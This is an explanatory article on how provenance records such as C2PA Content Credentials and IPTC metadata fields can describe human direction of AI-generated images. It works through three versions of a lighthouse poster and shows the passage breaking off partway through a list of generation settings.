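# Recording how much a human directed a piece of AI-generated media

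## What would a record of human direction contain, and who wants one?

A record of human direction describes what a person did to shape a piece of AI-generated media, and is attached or linked to that image, video, song or text. Human direction includes the person's ideas, scripts, instructions to the model, reference material, selection, edits and arrangement. The record would form part of the file's provenance, which Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* defines as the source and history of digital content.

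Most labels on AI-generated media show only that someone used AI, not what that person contributed. A fuller record would have to distinguish what happened, who decided it, and who deserves credit. Software can log what happened, such as a prompt at 10:04 and a crop at 10:20. Decisions are harder to log because a person can approve a change that the software proposed. A log cannot establish who deserves credit. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a paper on accountability in work that people share with AI, argues that a trace of contributions cannot settle whether AI help should reduce someone's professional credit, or who is responsible when a judgment shaped by AI causes harm. Those questions depend on the obligations and norms of the setting.

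### How a person works with a generative model

Work usually starts with a prompt, an instruction that describes the subject, style and perhaps lighting of the wanted output. A prompt can be as short as "cartoon spaceship", an example from the U.S. Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025). It can also be a long list of elements, and some tools accept a reference picture alongside the words. Some systems rewrite or expand the prompt before the model receives it, as ChatGPT did for OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3, so a record may need to distinguish the user's prompt from the one the model processed.

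The same prompt can produce a different picture each time because many image models start from random noise and refine it step by step. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. In Midjourney, an image generator, repeating a prompt with the same seed produces nearly identical images. Since results vary, users often generate several outputs and pick one, or reject them all. The chosen picture doesn't show how many others the user rejected.

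The user then revises the prompt by changing a few words, running the model again and comparing the results, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. *reComposer* (2026), which drew on interviews with people who build image generators or teach their use, describes this stage as muddled, with users unsure how much detail to include. Some ask a separate language model to write the prompt for them, and many abandon a session and start again. A log of the final session alone would omit much of that work, and another AI might have written some of the prompts in it.

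People also change part of an image by brushing over a region and typing what should appear there. The Copyright Office mentions Midjourney's version of this tool, Vary Region, in a passage that the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) reproduces. People can also draw. In *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026), 30 designers and design students refined images with text, with pen marks, and with both together, and rated the combination highest. A record that kept only typed prompts would omit the pen marks.

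After that, the maker may work outside the AI tool, retouching the picture by hand in an image editor, adding lettering, or assembling several outputs into a page or a film.

### One poster, three histories

Suppose a designer needs a poster of a lighthouse. She could make it in any of these ways:

- **Version A.** She types a one-sentence prompt and accepts the image that comes back.
- **Version B.** She draws the composition by hand and gives the sketch to the model as a reference. She writes forty prompts, selects among the outputs and retouches the chosen image manually.
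- **Version C.** She takes her own photograph of a lighthouse and has an AI model generate a new sky for it.

She used AI in all three cases, so a yes-or-no label treats the posters alike. TikTok's label for creators is of this kind. It covers content that was "completely generated or significantly edited by AI", according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a comparison of platform rules. Version A fits "completely generated", version C arguably fits "significantly edited", and all three posters could carry the same label. Meta uses an even shorter marker, "AI info".

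A scale with more steps helps only partly. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes six levels, from 0 for no AI to 5 for full AI. Level 5 applies to media that a model generated entirely from prompts, "regardless of subsequent human editing". Version A belongs at level 5, and Version B very probably does too. The designer could argue that her sketch was more than a prompt, but the retouching would not lower the score. Version C would get level 3 if the sky counts as a peripheral element, or level 4 if it counts as a large part of the image.

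So the scale separates the photograph from the generated posters, but it gives the same grade to a poster made from one sentence and a poster made with forty prompts, a drawing and hand finishing. This is defensible because Goumiri and colleagues grade AI involvement to show the public how much scrutiny a work needs. But it means that subtracting the AI's share from the whole doesn't give the amount of human direction. In version B, a model rendered nearly all of the picture, and a person still determined a good deal of it.

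### What the record could describe

Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that no single scale can capture the relevant distinctions, because they vary independently. For example, an AI-generated passage may have had a full human review, and a passage with a complete log may have had hardly any checking. Xexéo writes about text, but the point also applies to pictures. Research on credit and disclosure suggests at least five dimensions that a record might cover.

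A record of human direction would include the kind of contribution the person made. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company about writing with a human or AI partner. Respondents gave more credit for contributions of content, such as new ideas, than for contributions of form, such as grammar, structure and tone. For a poster, the equivalent contributions would include the idea, the composition, the colours and the finishing.

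He and colleagues defined **the amount** of a contribution as the quantity of text the partner supplied, from a few sentences to all of it. Quantity is harder to judge in pictures. The generated sky in version C might fill more than half the frame while the lighthouse remains the subject. Counting prompts works no better, since forty prompts could be forty deliberate corrections or forty retries in the hope of a better result.

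**Who took the initiative.** He and colleagues distinguish whether the partner acted unasked or on request from whether it supplied finished content or only recommendations. The finished file often doesn't show who took the initiative. Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Shaped What?* that an edit can look much the same whether the creator knew exactly what she wanted or accepted a direction that the AI suggested. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) criticises attribution methods that trace edits in the final work, because they come too late to show who introduced the goals. Research by Kim and colleagues, reviewed in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, suggests that AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction and more on small decisions, which users do not always recognise. A person's own account of who decided what may therefore be sincere but incomplete.

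A record could show **how closely the output follows the instruction**. The U.S. Copyright Office tested this with Google's Gemini chatbot, using a prompt that asked for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, in stormy weather and with highly detailed wood. The image included the spectacles and pipe but not the detailed wood. Gemini also filled in the breed, colouring and pose, which the prompt didn't specify, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat. A newer image model might well include the wood, but it would still have to fill in details the prompt leaves out, such as the breed.

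**Who reviewed the result.** IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* presents a questionnaire that generates a standard statement about AI use. The questionnaire asks how much work the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the final work. Approval matters for responsibility even if the reviewer created nothing. But a person can approve a work after only a glance, and the questionnaire relies on people to answer honestly.

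Applied to the three posters, the dimensions separate what the label merged:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of contribution | Idea | Idea, composition, selection, retouching | Photograph, choice of a new sky |
| Amount | One sentence | Forty prompts, a sketch, hand edits | Everything except the sky |
| Initiative | Designer for the subject, model for the details | Designer for the composition; unclear for details that emerged along the way | Designer for the photograph; unclear for the sky if the software suggested it |
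| Match with the instruction | Loose, since the prompt specified little | Open to comparison with the sketch and prompts | Relevant to the sky only |
| Review | Accepted one output | Compared outputs and corrected one | Unknown without more evidence |

Some of these entries could come from software and some only from the designer. An observed claim is one the software logged, such as the forty prompts. A declared claim is what a person says she did. The designer's statement that she drew the sketch by hand would normally be a declared claim, unless she kept a process record, which is evidence of how the work took shape, such as drafts, layered files or a screen recording.

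### How the information stays with a file

Metadata is information that accompanies the picture or sound in a file, such as the date of a photograph. It can hold a detailed history, but a screenshot doesn't copy it.

A digital signature is a code that a signer computes from data with a secret key, so that others can check who signed the data and whether anyone has altered it since. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper from the industry coalition behind the main standard for signed provenance records, describes a signature in each record. The signature lets others detect tampering but doesn't make the signed statement true, so it would still be valid if the designer declared forty prompts but wrote three.

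A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal inside the content, for example invisible changes to the pixels that software can detect. It can survive copying that strips metadata, although manipulation can undermine it. It generally holds far too little data for a history like version B's.

### Who would use the record

The six professional artists and designers whom Sahni and colleagues interviewed before building an experimental image editor wanted to communicate how they worked with AI, not just whether they had used it. Some creators fear that a bare AI label will hide their own work. For *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) spoke to a creator of finance and economics posts who used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. This person had not disclosed the edits, and worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. When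 LeeYouk later had 15 creators fill in disclosures for three images each, they chose to show viewers only the purpose of the AI use, not the technique, in 33 of the 45 submissions.

Audiences want different things from different works. The four viewers in LeeYouk's early interviews valued effort and new creative possibilities in AI-assisted films and playful videos, but worried about fabrication in news. The sample is very small, but the distinction makes sense for the lighthouse. Someone buying the poster may care whether the designer drew the composition, while someone reading about last night's storm needs to know that the sky in version C is not the one the camera recorded, and has no interest in her forty prompts for version B. Both have only a few seconds and need a short answer.

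Platforms handle too many uploads to read production histories, so they need standard codes that software can check. C2PA lists platform operators among its intended readers because they may want to verify the provenance of incoming files and enforce policies based on it. Platforms also control whether anyone else sees a record. *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (Paoli, 2026) covers a Microsoft report that calls on social media sites to preserve provenance data when users upload files.

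Copyright registrars ask only which parts of the work a human authored. In the United States, copyright requires human authorship, so an applicant whose work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material should disclose it and briefly describe the human contribution. By January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, with the registration covering only the human part. For version C, the designer could point to her photograph. For version B, she would have to say what her sketch and retouching added to the final image. The hours she spent would not help her, because copyright does not reward effort as such.

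Courts need evidence that can withstand an opponent's challenge. Registration allows a US copyright owner to enforce her rights in court, where a person accused of copying version B has every reason to argue that the model made it. A brief statement to the registrar will not help the designer much in that dispute. Dated sketches, prompt logs, rejected outputs and layered files might, since the other side can examine them. But publishing the same material with every copy of the poster could harm the designer, since it may include work she wants to protect. One artist whom LeeYouk interviewed regarded prompts as proprietary creative work.

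## How does a signed provenance record describe human and AI steps?

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) draws on two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and the BBC and Microsoft's Project Origin, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Records that follow the coalition's open standard are publicly called Content Credentials. They can list the steps behind a picture, recording or document, name the software for each step, and show whether that step used generative AI.

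### How the record fits together

The basic unit of the record is an assertion, a single statement about the file. An assertion might list edits, hold a small preview image or give the make of a camera. The program that produces the record, such as an image editor or the software inside a camera, writes a claim that indexes the assertions. The claim includes a hash of each assertion, a short code that changes if anyone alters the assertion. The program then signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest.

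One assertion, the "hard binding," ties the manifest to the content by storing a hash of the file, excluding the space the manifest occupies. Software that checks the file computes the hash again. If someone has repainted the lighthouse door in the image since the signing, the hashes differ and the check fails. Version 2.3 of the standard (December 2025) extended hard binding to plain text, and C2PA requires checking software to reject the manifest if someone has copied only part of the passage. A manifest is usually stored inside the file, but a program can store it in a separate "sidecar" file.

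When a file passes from one program to another, the new program adds its own manifest and keeps the old one. Suppose the designer generates a lighthouse in one tool and retouches it in another. The editor's manifest lists the generated picture as an ingredient, C2PA's term for a file or input that went into the work, and gives its relationship to the new file:

- `parentOf` for a file that she opened and changed
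- `componentOf` for a file that she placed inside a larger work
- `inputTo` for material that she gave to a model, which can include a prompt.

The newest manifest describes the current file, and checking software traces the file's ingredients back through older manifests. This history may have gaps. C2PA's July 2026 white paper allows a program to summarise a branch of the history by giving the ingredient a single code for how it originated, which can hide the individual steps.

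The signature normally belongs to the maker of the software or device, not to the designer. C2PA therefore separates "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, from "gathered" ones, which came from elsewhere. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for developers, puts a crop that the program performed in the created group and anything a person typed in the gathered group. This resembles the difference between observed and declared claims, but the two don't reliably match, because the initiative's software kit treats everything except the hard binding as gathered unless the developer changes the settings. A program could therefore log an edit accurately but list it among the assertions its maker does not vouch for.

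### The list of actions

The list of actions is the assertion that matters most for human direction. An ordinary manifest has to begin with either `c2pa.created`, which means the file is new, whether it came from a camera, a blank canvas or a text prompt, or `c2pa.opened`, which means someone started from an existing file.

Other actions describe what happened next. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, has standard names for more than twenty, and companies can add their own. These are among the most relevant to the posters:

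- `c2pa.edited`: a general editorial change
- `c2pa.placed`: the addition of another file, such as a logo
- `c2pa.enhanced`: noise reduction, sharpening and similar improvements
- `c2pa.cropped`: the removal of part of the picture
- `c2pa.drawing`: changes with brushes, an eraser or other drawing tools
- `c2pa.unknown`: a change that the program cannot identify.

The action names can be applied loosely. C2PA reserves "enhanced" for changes that don't alter the content's meaning, so replacing the sky should count as an edit. But the white paper's sample of a generative AI modification uses `c2pa.enhanced`, so someone reading such a record can't assume that the AI only sharpened the picture.

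An action can also include a `softwareAgent` field, which names the program and its version, and a `when` field, which gives the time. C2PA calls this time-stamp "non-trusted" because it comes from the program and has no outside confirmation. A free-text description can add something like "Paintbrush tool", and a parameters field can hold exact settings. In an example from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe contrast adjustment has the value 26.

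After the opening action, the list need not follow the order of events. Without timestamps, a reader could not tell whether the designer cropped her photograph before or after the AI changed the sky. The list may also be incomplete. A program can use a field called `allActionsIncluded` to declare whether the list is complete, and version 2.3 recommends doing so for every list. If the field is missing, readers may assume that there were other steps. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a valid signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

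When a program uses a file as an ingredient, C2PA allows it to delete certain assertions from the older manifest, such as a preview image, but not the actions list.

### Codes for AI and human work

A digital source type is a code for how content came into being. The codes come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains standard vocabularies for the news industry. In a C2PA record, the code can apply to a single action, and the white paper treats it as the main signal by which software recognises AI content. Four codes cover most mixtures of human and AI work. The definitions here follow IPTC's *Digital Source Type*:

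| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | An AI model created the media | A lighthouse generated from a prompt |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced the media | A photograph with a new AI sky |
| `compositeSynthetic` | A mix of several elements, at least one of them from generative AI | A photograph combined with a separately generated boat |
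| `humanEdits` | One or more people augmented, corrected or enhanced the media with non-generative tools | Retouching by hand |

IPTC added the code for AI edits in July 2023 because its existing code for composites was not specific enough for inpainting, in which a model fills an area inside a picture, and outpainting, in which it extends the picture beyond its edges. In September 2024, IPTC replaced its code for "minor human edits" with the current code for human edits because deciding what counts as minor is subjective. That is a fair reason, but the change also removed the code's only indication of how much the person had done.

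These codes depend on the tool, not on who made the decision. Suppose the designer wants to remove a seagull from her picture. If she paints over it with a brush, the code is `humanEdits`. If she circles it and asks a model to remove it, the code is `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. She makes the same decision in both cases, and the results may look identical.

The C2PA white paper and IPTC also differ somewhat in their definitions. The white paper uses `humanEdits` for "content produced by a human", while IPTC has another code, `digitalCreation`, for a new work that a person makes with non-generative tools. A platform that looks only for `humanEdits` would miss original drawings labeled `digitalCreation`.

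### Regions of interest

A source type can apply to a whole action even if the action affected one corner of a picture. To be more precise, a program can add a region of interest, which marks the part of the file that changed. The white paper gives examples for several kinds of media:

- **Image.** AI removed a tree from the background. The region is a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, with its position in the picture.
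- **Video.** AI replaced a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds. The region combines that stretch of time with a rectangle around the face.
- **Audio.** AI replaced a vocal phrase between 68 and 72 seconds. A program can also identify the track, which would separate the singer from the band.
- **Text.** An AI writing assistant generated paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section of a PDF.

Regions can also be polygons, which suit irregular areas such as a sky with a lighthouse in front of it. Coordinates given as percentages instead of pixels still work after someone resizes the image. A viewing program could then outline the AI-generated part. C2PA has not specified how such programs should use regions that combine several kinds of range, such as time and area.

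People's changes can have regions too, so an editor could mark the part of the lighthouse the designer repainted. But many creative tools don't work in clearly defined areas, and C2PA lets them omit the region. A missing region therefore doesn't mean the change affected the whole file.

### Records for the three lighthouse posters

The following records are simplified versions of what C2PA software could write for the posters. They leave out the hashes and signatures, and the times are invented.

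In version A, the designer typed one sentence and accepted the result:

```
Manifest 1: image generator
  10:04  c2pa.created   trainedAlgorithmicMedia
```

This record shows that a model made the picture, when, and with which program, but not how little the designer did. It could list the same actions for someone who spent a week wording the prompt or rejected a hundred pictures before choosing this one. Each rejected picture would be a separate file with its own manifest, and the chosen file wouldn't link to the others.

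In version B, she drew a sketch, wrote forty prompts, picked an output and retouched it:

```
Manifest 1: image generator
  14:32  c2pa.created   trainedAlgorithmicMedia
         ingredient: sketch (inputTo)

Manifest 2: image editor
  15:10  c2pa.opened    parent: generated picture
  15:25  c2pa.drawing   humanEdits   region: top of tower
```

The record now shows human work after the AI step, and it lists the sketch if the generator supports this. It does not prove that she drew the sketch. If she scanned a drawing from paper, the closest IPTC code would describe a digitised print, no matter who drew it. The record also does not show that she chose among the outputs.

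The software determines whether the record reflects all forty prompts. If each prompt starts a new picture, the record covers only the last picture. But a generator that revises the previous picture each time could write an "opened" and an "edited" action for every round, so the same work would produce a long history.

The software's design can even change where the work appears to begin. C2PA limits `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` to works made "without the direct use of pre-existing media assets as primary inputs". A sketch that fixes the whole composition is arguably a primary input. A program could therefore record that it opened the designer's drawing and edited it with AI:

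```
Manifest 1: AI image tool
  14:32  c2pa.opened    parent: sketch
  14:32  c2pa.edited    compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia
```

This record starts with a drawing that the AI modifies, while the earlier one starts with an AI picture that a person modifies, even though the designer did the same things in both cases. The white paper presents its examples as guidance for common situations, not rules, so two developers could reasonably record the same work differently.

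In version C, she photographed a lighthouse and had a model generate a new sky:

```
Manifest 1: camera
  07:15  c2pa.created   digitalCapture

Manifest 2: image editor
  09:40  c2pa.opened    parent: photograph
  09:42  c2pa.edited    compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia
                        region: sky
```

The standard works best here because the record separates the photograph from the AI edit and shows which part of the picture changed, which is what a reader of the storm report needs to know. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) cites this kind of separation as a benefit of applying AI codes to individual actions. If the designer had generated the sky as a separate file and added it, the editor would write `c2pa.placed` instead, with the sky as a component.

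The result depends on whether her camera supports the standard. If it doesn't, the first manifest is missing, and software that checks the record lists the photograph as an ingredient of unknown provenance. The editor may still attach a code identifying the photograph's source, but nothing from the camera would support that code.

C2PA also recommends that a manifest include or point to a thumbnail of each ingredient. A viewer could then compare the original sky with the new one in version C, or the generated picture before and after retouching in version B. The version B comparison would give a better idea of how much she edited than any code in the list, though thumbnails are too small to show fine repair work.

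Most people would see much less than these lists. C2PA's design guidance describes four increasing levels of detail: a sign that a record exists, a summary, a full display, and a forensic tool. A summary that mentions only the use of AI would make the three posters look alike again.

### Crops, repaints and decisions

The `humanEdits` code is the same whether someone trims the edge of the lighthouse picture or repaints the whole tower. The action name can distinguish the two edits, since trimming is `c2pa.cropped` and repainting is `c2pa.drawing`. But a program may use the general name `c2pa.edited` for both, as the white paper does in its sample of human edits to an AI image. The record then has no standard field that distinguishes them, although a description or a region might help.

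Even the more specific action names don't measure effort or importance. One brushstroke and a day of painting both count as drawing. An optional true-or-false field shows whether an action happened more than once, but not how many times. A program can also store the exact position of a contrast slider, so the record may describe a small technical adjustment more precisely than the work that gave the picture its character.

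A region has a similar limitation. It can outline the new sky, but the action, code and outline would be the same whether the designer asked for storm clouds or accepted the program's suggestion.

Earlier versions of the standard came slightly closer to recording who was involved, because their actions list had an "actors" field. C2PA removed the field in version 2.0 (January 2024), along with the identification of people in the information about assertions. The coalition was moving to a system of trust based on certificates for hardware and software, and the standard no longer counted people and organisations as actors. Restoring the field would not fully solve the problem, because it could name the retoucher who made an edit, but the retoucher may have been following an art director's instructions.

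### How the fields developed

The first version of the C2PA standard appeared in December 2021, before IPTC had a code for generative AI. IPTC introduced that code, `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, in June 2022. In October 2022, version 1.2 of the standard let programs attach source types to actions. Version 1.3 (April 2023) added a more detailed actions list, regions of interest and ways to store other data inside a manifest. Version 1.4 (November 2023) added regions for text formats.

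Version 2.1 made the opening action compulsory in September 2024, the same month IPTC adopted `humanEdits`. Version 2.3 refined the actions for audio and watermarks. By version 2.4, which the July 2026 white paper cites, the standard also had an AI disclosure assertion. This assertion can identify the model and include an optional human oversight level, a broad category for a person's involvement.

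Most of these changes made the description of files and software more precise. The description of people improved less consistently. It gained a code for edits and a field for oversight but lost the field for who performed an action.

### Which tools write these records

Support for the basic record is now common. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to include it, and Adobe builds it into its Creative Cloud programs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant* describes a marketing tool that automatically attaches a new record to every image it generates.

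OpenAI began adding C2PA data with DALL·E 3 and now includes it in images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers. It also adds a SynthID watermark to these images in case the metadata is lost.

Google attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photograph from its Pixel Camera app. If a photograph already has a record, Google Photos adds to it after any edit, such as a simple crop or the use of the AI tool Magic Eraser. If a photograph has no record, Google Photos creates one only after an AI edit. If someone adjusts an old photograph that has no record by hand and then erases a passer-by with AI, the new record therefore starts with the AI step and omits the earlier adjustments.

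The labels users see are even simpler. When a writer for Android Authority tried a Pixel 10, crops, brightness changes and filters all produced the same tag. Erasing, moving or resizing something with generative AI added the words "Edited with AI tools". The phone's strongest zoom, which uses generative AI to produce detail, added the same words, though the photographer may not think of zooming as editing.

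It is harder to establish how many tools write the more detailed fields. In July 2026, C2PA counted more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates. When it launched version 2.3, C2PA said that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications. Neither figure shows how many applications mark regions, name specific edits or declare that their list of actions is complete. A generator that writes just one "created" action and one AI code also counts as an application of the standard, and its records would look like the one for version A.

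## Can the record hold the prompts and state the level of human involvement?

The action lists for the lighthouse posters left out what the designer asked the model to do. A C2PA manifest can also hold her prompt, her sketch and the model's settings, if the image generator's developer chooses to include them. A newer C2PA field records the level of human involvement as one of three categories, and IPTC has separate fields for the prompt and the name of the person who wrote it.

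### Prompts, sketches and settings as ingredients

C2PA uses the term "generation recipe" for the inputs that went into an AI model. They can include:

- a text prompt
- a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain
- reference images, such as a sketch or an example of the wanted style
- a mask, which marks part of an image for the model
- the seed and other settings.

Each input becomes a separate ingredient with the relationship `inputTo`. For a text prompt, the ingredient has a title, a format and a type code, `c2pa.types.generator.prompt`, which lets software find prompts without reading them. The prompt's wording is in another assertion, and the ingredient stores its hash. C2PA also lets an ingredient link to data stored elsewhere, again with a hash.

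A generator could write these ingredients for version B (the values are invented):

```
Manifest 1: image generator
  inputTo  Prompt            "Lighthouse on a low cliff at dusk, seen from
                              the beach, flat colours, wide empty sky"
  inputTo  Negative prompt   "people, boats, lettering"
  inputTo  Reference image   sketch.png
  inputTo  Settings          seed 518204, guidance scale 7, steps 40
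```

This shows much more of her direction than the action list did. A viewer could see how much of the composition came from the sketch by comparing it with the generated picture. The prompt shows that someone asked for the empty sky. The editor's manifest would still list her retouching among the actions.

However, not every `inputTo` ingredient is a human contribution. C2PA uses the same relationship for the dataset that trained the model, and in one example for the model itself. An ingredient's standard fields also don't record who wrote a prompt, so the ingredient could look the same if the designer had asked a chatbot to write it. In principle, the generator could label such a prompt as AI-generated, because C2PA allows a digital source type on any ingredient without its own manifest. But a generator usually can't tell where pasted text came from. Software that checks the record will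 list the prompt's provenance as unknown, which C2PA doesn't treat as an error.

Some generators rewrite the user's prompt. C2PA's sample ingredient holds the "text prompt provided to the diffusion model", which in that case would be the rewritten version. A developer could store both versions and explain the difference in the description field. But version 2.2 of the standard has one type code for all prompts, so software could not reliably tell the user's words from the generator's additions.

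The record can also omit the link between a prompt and its result. A file with the relationship `parentOf` needs an "opened" action, and one with `componentOf` needs a "placed" action, but `inputTo` requires no action. Suppose the designer generates the lighthouse and then asks the same tool to add gulls. If the tool writes one manifest for both steps, the manifest may list two prompts without showing which step each belongs to.

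If another designer uses the poster in a collage, the embedded prompt also becomes part of the collage's record unless someone redacts it. C2PA therefore advises developers to consider the size of the data before embedding it, and in its white paper tells them to get the prompt author's consent.

### Forty prompts and the rejected pictures

Each example in C2PA's white paper covers a single run of a model. Which of the designer's forty prompts are recorded therefore depends on how her tool works and how its developer interprets `inputTo`, which C2PA defines as an input to a process "that led to the creation or modification of this asset".

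As with the action lists, the prompts build up in the file only if she keeps revising one picture. If each prompt starts a new picture, the earlier prompts influenced what she typed next but, on a strict reading, were not inputs to the picture she chose. With a chatbot, the model may process the earlier messages again each time it makes a picture, so the developer could reasonably record the whole conversation as the input.

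A developer could also store all forty prompts regardless of the definition. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing ingredients*, a guide to its software kit, explains how to number the labels of repeated ingredients consecutively. C2PA allows a date and time for each ingredient, which could preserve the order of the prompts. A reader could then follow the changes in wording across the forty prompts, but would not see the pictures that led to those changes.

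A rejected picture that the designer fed back to the model as a reference would count as an `inputTo` ingredient. The other rejected pictures fit none of the three relationships, because she didn't open and edit them, place them in the poster or give them to the model. A company could create its own assertion for them, but software from other companies might not be able to interpret it.

### The human oversight level

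The AI disclosure assertion, `c2pa.ai-disclosure`, is a more direct attempt to describe a person's involvement. It is not among the standard assertions in version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, and version 2.4 appears to have introduced it. The assertion can contain:

```
c2pa.ai-disclosure
  modelType             required
  modelName             optional
  modelIdentifier       optional
  humanOversightLevel   optional
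  scientificDomain      optional
```

The only required field is the type of model, so a tool can follow the standard without disclosing anything about the person's involvement. A typical value, `c2pa.types.model.onnx`, refers to a technical format for storing models and would mean little to someone buying a poster. C2PA encourages developers to fill in the optional fields when they have the information, but one of its examples includes the model's name and omits the oversight level.

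Google (2026) lists three values for the oversight level in the source code of its provenance software:

- `fully_autonomous`
- `prompt_guided`
- `human_validated`.

Comments in the code attribute these values to the C2PA specification and describe the file as matching version 2.4. C2PA's white paper uses `prompt_guided` in a sample but doesn't mention the other two. Neither the code nor the white paper defines the values, so readers have to infer their meanings from their names.

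Version A and version B would both be `prompt_guided`, because the category covers both one sentence typed in ten seconds and hundreds of revisions over a month. The REAL scale from Goumiri and colleagues also gives the two versions the same rating. They modelled it on the standard levels of driving automation, which run from a car with no automation to one that needs no driver. The comparison works less well for pictures, because a driver who takes the wheel replaces the software for a while, but a designer who writes a more exact prompt still leaves all the rendering to the model.

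Version C is also hard to label. Many image editors can replace a sky with a button, so the designer may never write a prompt. In that case `prompt_guided` would be inaccurate, but `fully_autonomous` would be wrong too, because she decided to replace the sky and chose the photograph.

The third value, `human_validated`, describes checking rather than directing. A newspaper editor who approves an automatically generated weather illustration after a brief look could justify using it. The designer in version B both directed and checked her picture, but the field takes only one value. The record omits her review if her software writes `prompt_guided`, and doesn't distinguish her from the newspaper editor if it writes `human_validated`. Google's code describes the field as the "degree of human intervention", so people may read the values as a ranking with `human_validated` at the top, which would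 place the editor's approval above the designer's forty prompts.

The scale makes more sense for questions of responsibility. Someone reading about last night's storm may want to know whether anyone checked the picture, and `fully_autonomous` would be a useful warning on material that an AI agent published without human review. Three broad values are also easy for a platform to process. C2PA promotes the assertion as going "well beyond a binary" AI label, which is true of the information about the model, but the assertion goes only slightly beyond a binary on human direction.

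Who chooses the value also matters. A generator can detect that it received a prompt, so it could automatically write `prompt_guided` for every picture. This would add little information beyond the source code for AI-generated media, and it could be misleading if another program sent the prompt. The generator can't detect whether someone reviewed the picture carefully. At most, it can log that someone pressed an "approve" button.

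C2PA attaches the assertion to a particular action or ingredient, so different AI steps in one work can have different levels. This helps with a film in which a person closely directed one scene and left another to the software, but not much with version B, where the retouching happened later in another program.

Xexéo's proposal for text rates directing and checking on separate scales. It uses a string of codes, such as `|F4|G4|E2|I4|C2|T2|`, with a number for each aspect of the work. G4 means that the text came from repeated exchanges with an AI, and E2 means that a person reviewed part of it. C2 and T2 give the levels of human control and traceability. The codes can apply to a whole document or a single paragraph, and software can turn them into an ordinary sentence for readers.

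A similar system for images could give versions A and B the same code for AI generation and different codes for human control, but someone would have to choose every code. Software might help with traceability, but designers would usually assess the level of control themselves.

### IPTC's fields for prompts

IPTC added four properties for AI-generated images to its Photo Metadata Standard in November 2025, and its video standard has counterparts. These fields work without a C2PA manifest. They would describe version B only partly:

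| Property | Content | What it would miss in version B |
|---|---|---|
| AI Prompt Information | The prompt or prompts, including things to leave out | Which picture each prompt produced |
| AI Prompt Writer Name | The person who wrote the prompt | Her sketch and retouching |
| AI System Used | The AI service or model | The image editor she used afterwards |
| AI System Version Used | The version, if known | Nothing, if the service reveals its version |

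IPTC's field for the prompt writer's name partly makes up for C2PA's lack of a standard place to record it. IPTC notes that this person "should not be considered as the image creator". The note prevents software from automatically copying the name into the creator field, where a photographer's name would normally go. It also keeps the record of who wrote the prompt separate from any claim to credit for the image.

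But besides recording who wrote the prompt, the rule settles part of the credit question in advance. It treats the person who typed one sentence for version A the same as the person who wrote forty prompts for version B. The designer of version B might still claim to be a creator because of her drawing and retouching, and the note doesn't clearly rule that out, since it covers only prompts.

IPTC's draft also proposed a field for reference images, but the four new properties in the published standard don't include one, so they have no place for the designer's sketch. This is a significant omission for version B, because the sketch determined the composition. C2PA can store the sketch itself as an ingredient, or at least its hash and a thumbnail.

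The IPTC fields are easy to fill in by hand, and IPTC's suggested help text for software uses the word "enter" for each piece of information. ExifTool, a free program for reading and changing metadata, has supported the fields since October 2025. They are therefore practical for a picture library that receives images from many generators, but anyone with the file can also rewrite the prompt. A program can protect the entries from unnoticed changes by copying them into an assertion in a signed C2PA manifest.

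### Open image tools

Some open-source image tools saved prompts in files well before IPTC created its fields. AUTOMATIC1111's Stable Diffusion web UI, a popular program for running image models on a home computer, by default writes text into each PNG image that typically includes the prompt, negative prompt, seed, number of steps, image size and model. A user can recover these settings by loading the image back into the program.

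ComfyUI, another open-source tool, represents image generation as a diagram of connected steps. By default, it saves the whole diagram in the image file, and dragging the file into the program restores the diagram. The diagram can show much more about the process than a prompt alone, such as whether two models were used in sequence or a separate step sharpened faces.

These tools save the information mainly so that users can repeat and share their work. It isn't signed, users can turn it off, and many websites remove it when someone uploads a picture. It is also weak evidence of who made the decisions. A complicated ComfyUI diagram may have taken weeks of experiments, or the user may have downloaded it and changed one word. For version B, the diagram would normally include the name of the sketch file but not the sketch itself. It would describe only the run that produced the saved picture,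 so any earlier prompts would be in other files, if the designer kept them.

### Why a saved prompt may not reproduce the picture

Saving the seed along with a prompt is not always enough to reproduce a picture, because other settings matter too. C2PA's sample recipe includes:

- the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture
- the number of steps in which the model removes noise
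- the scheduler, which is the method that determines how much noise it removes at each step.

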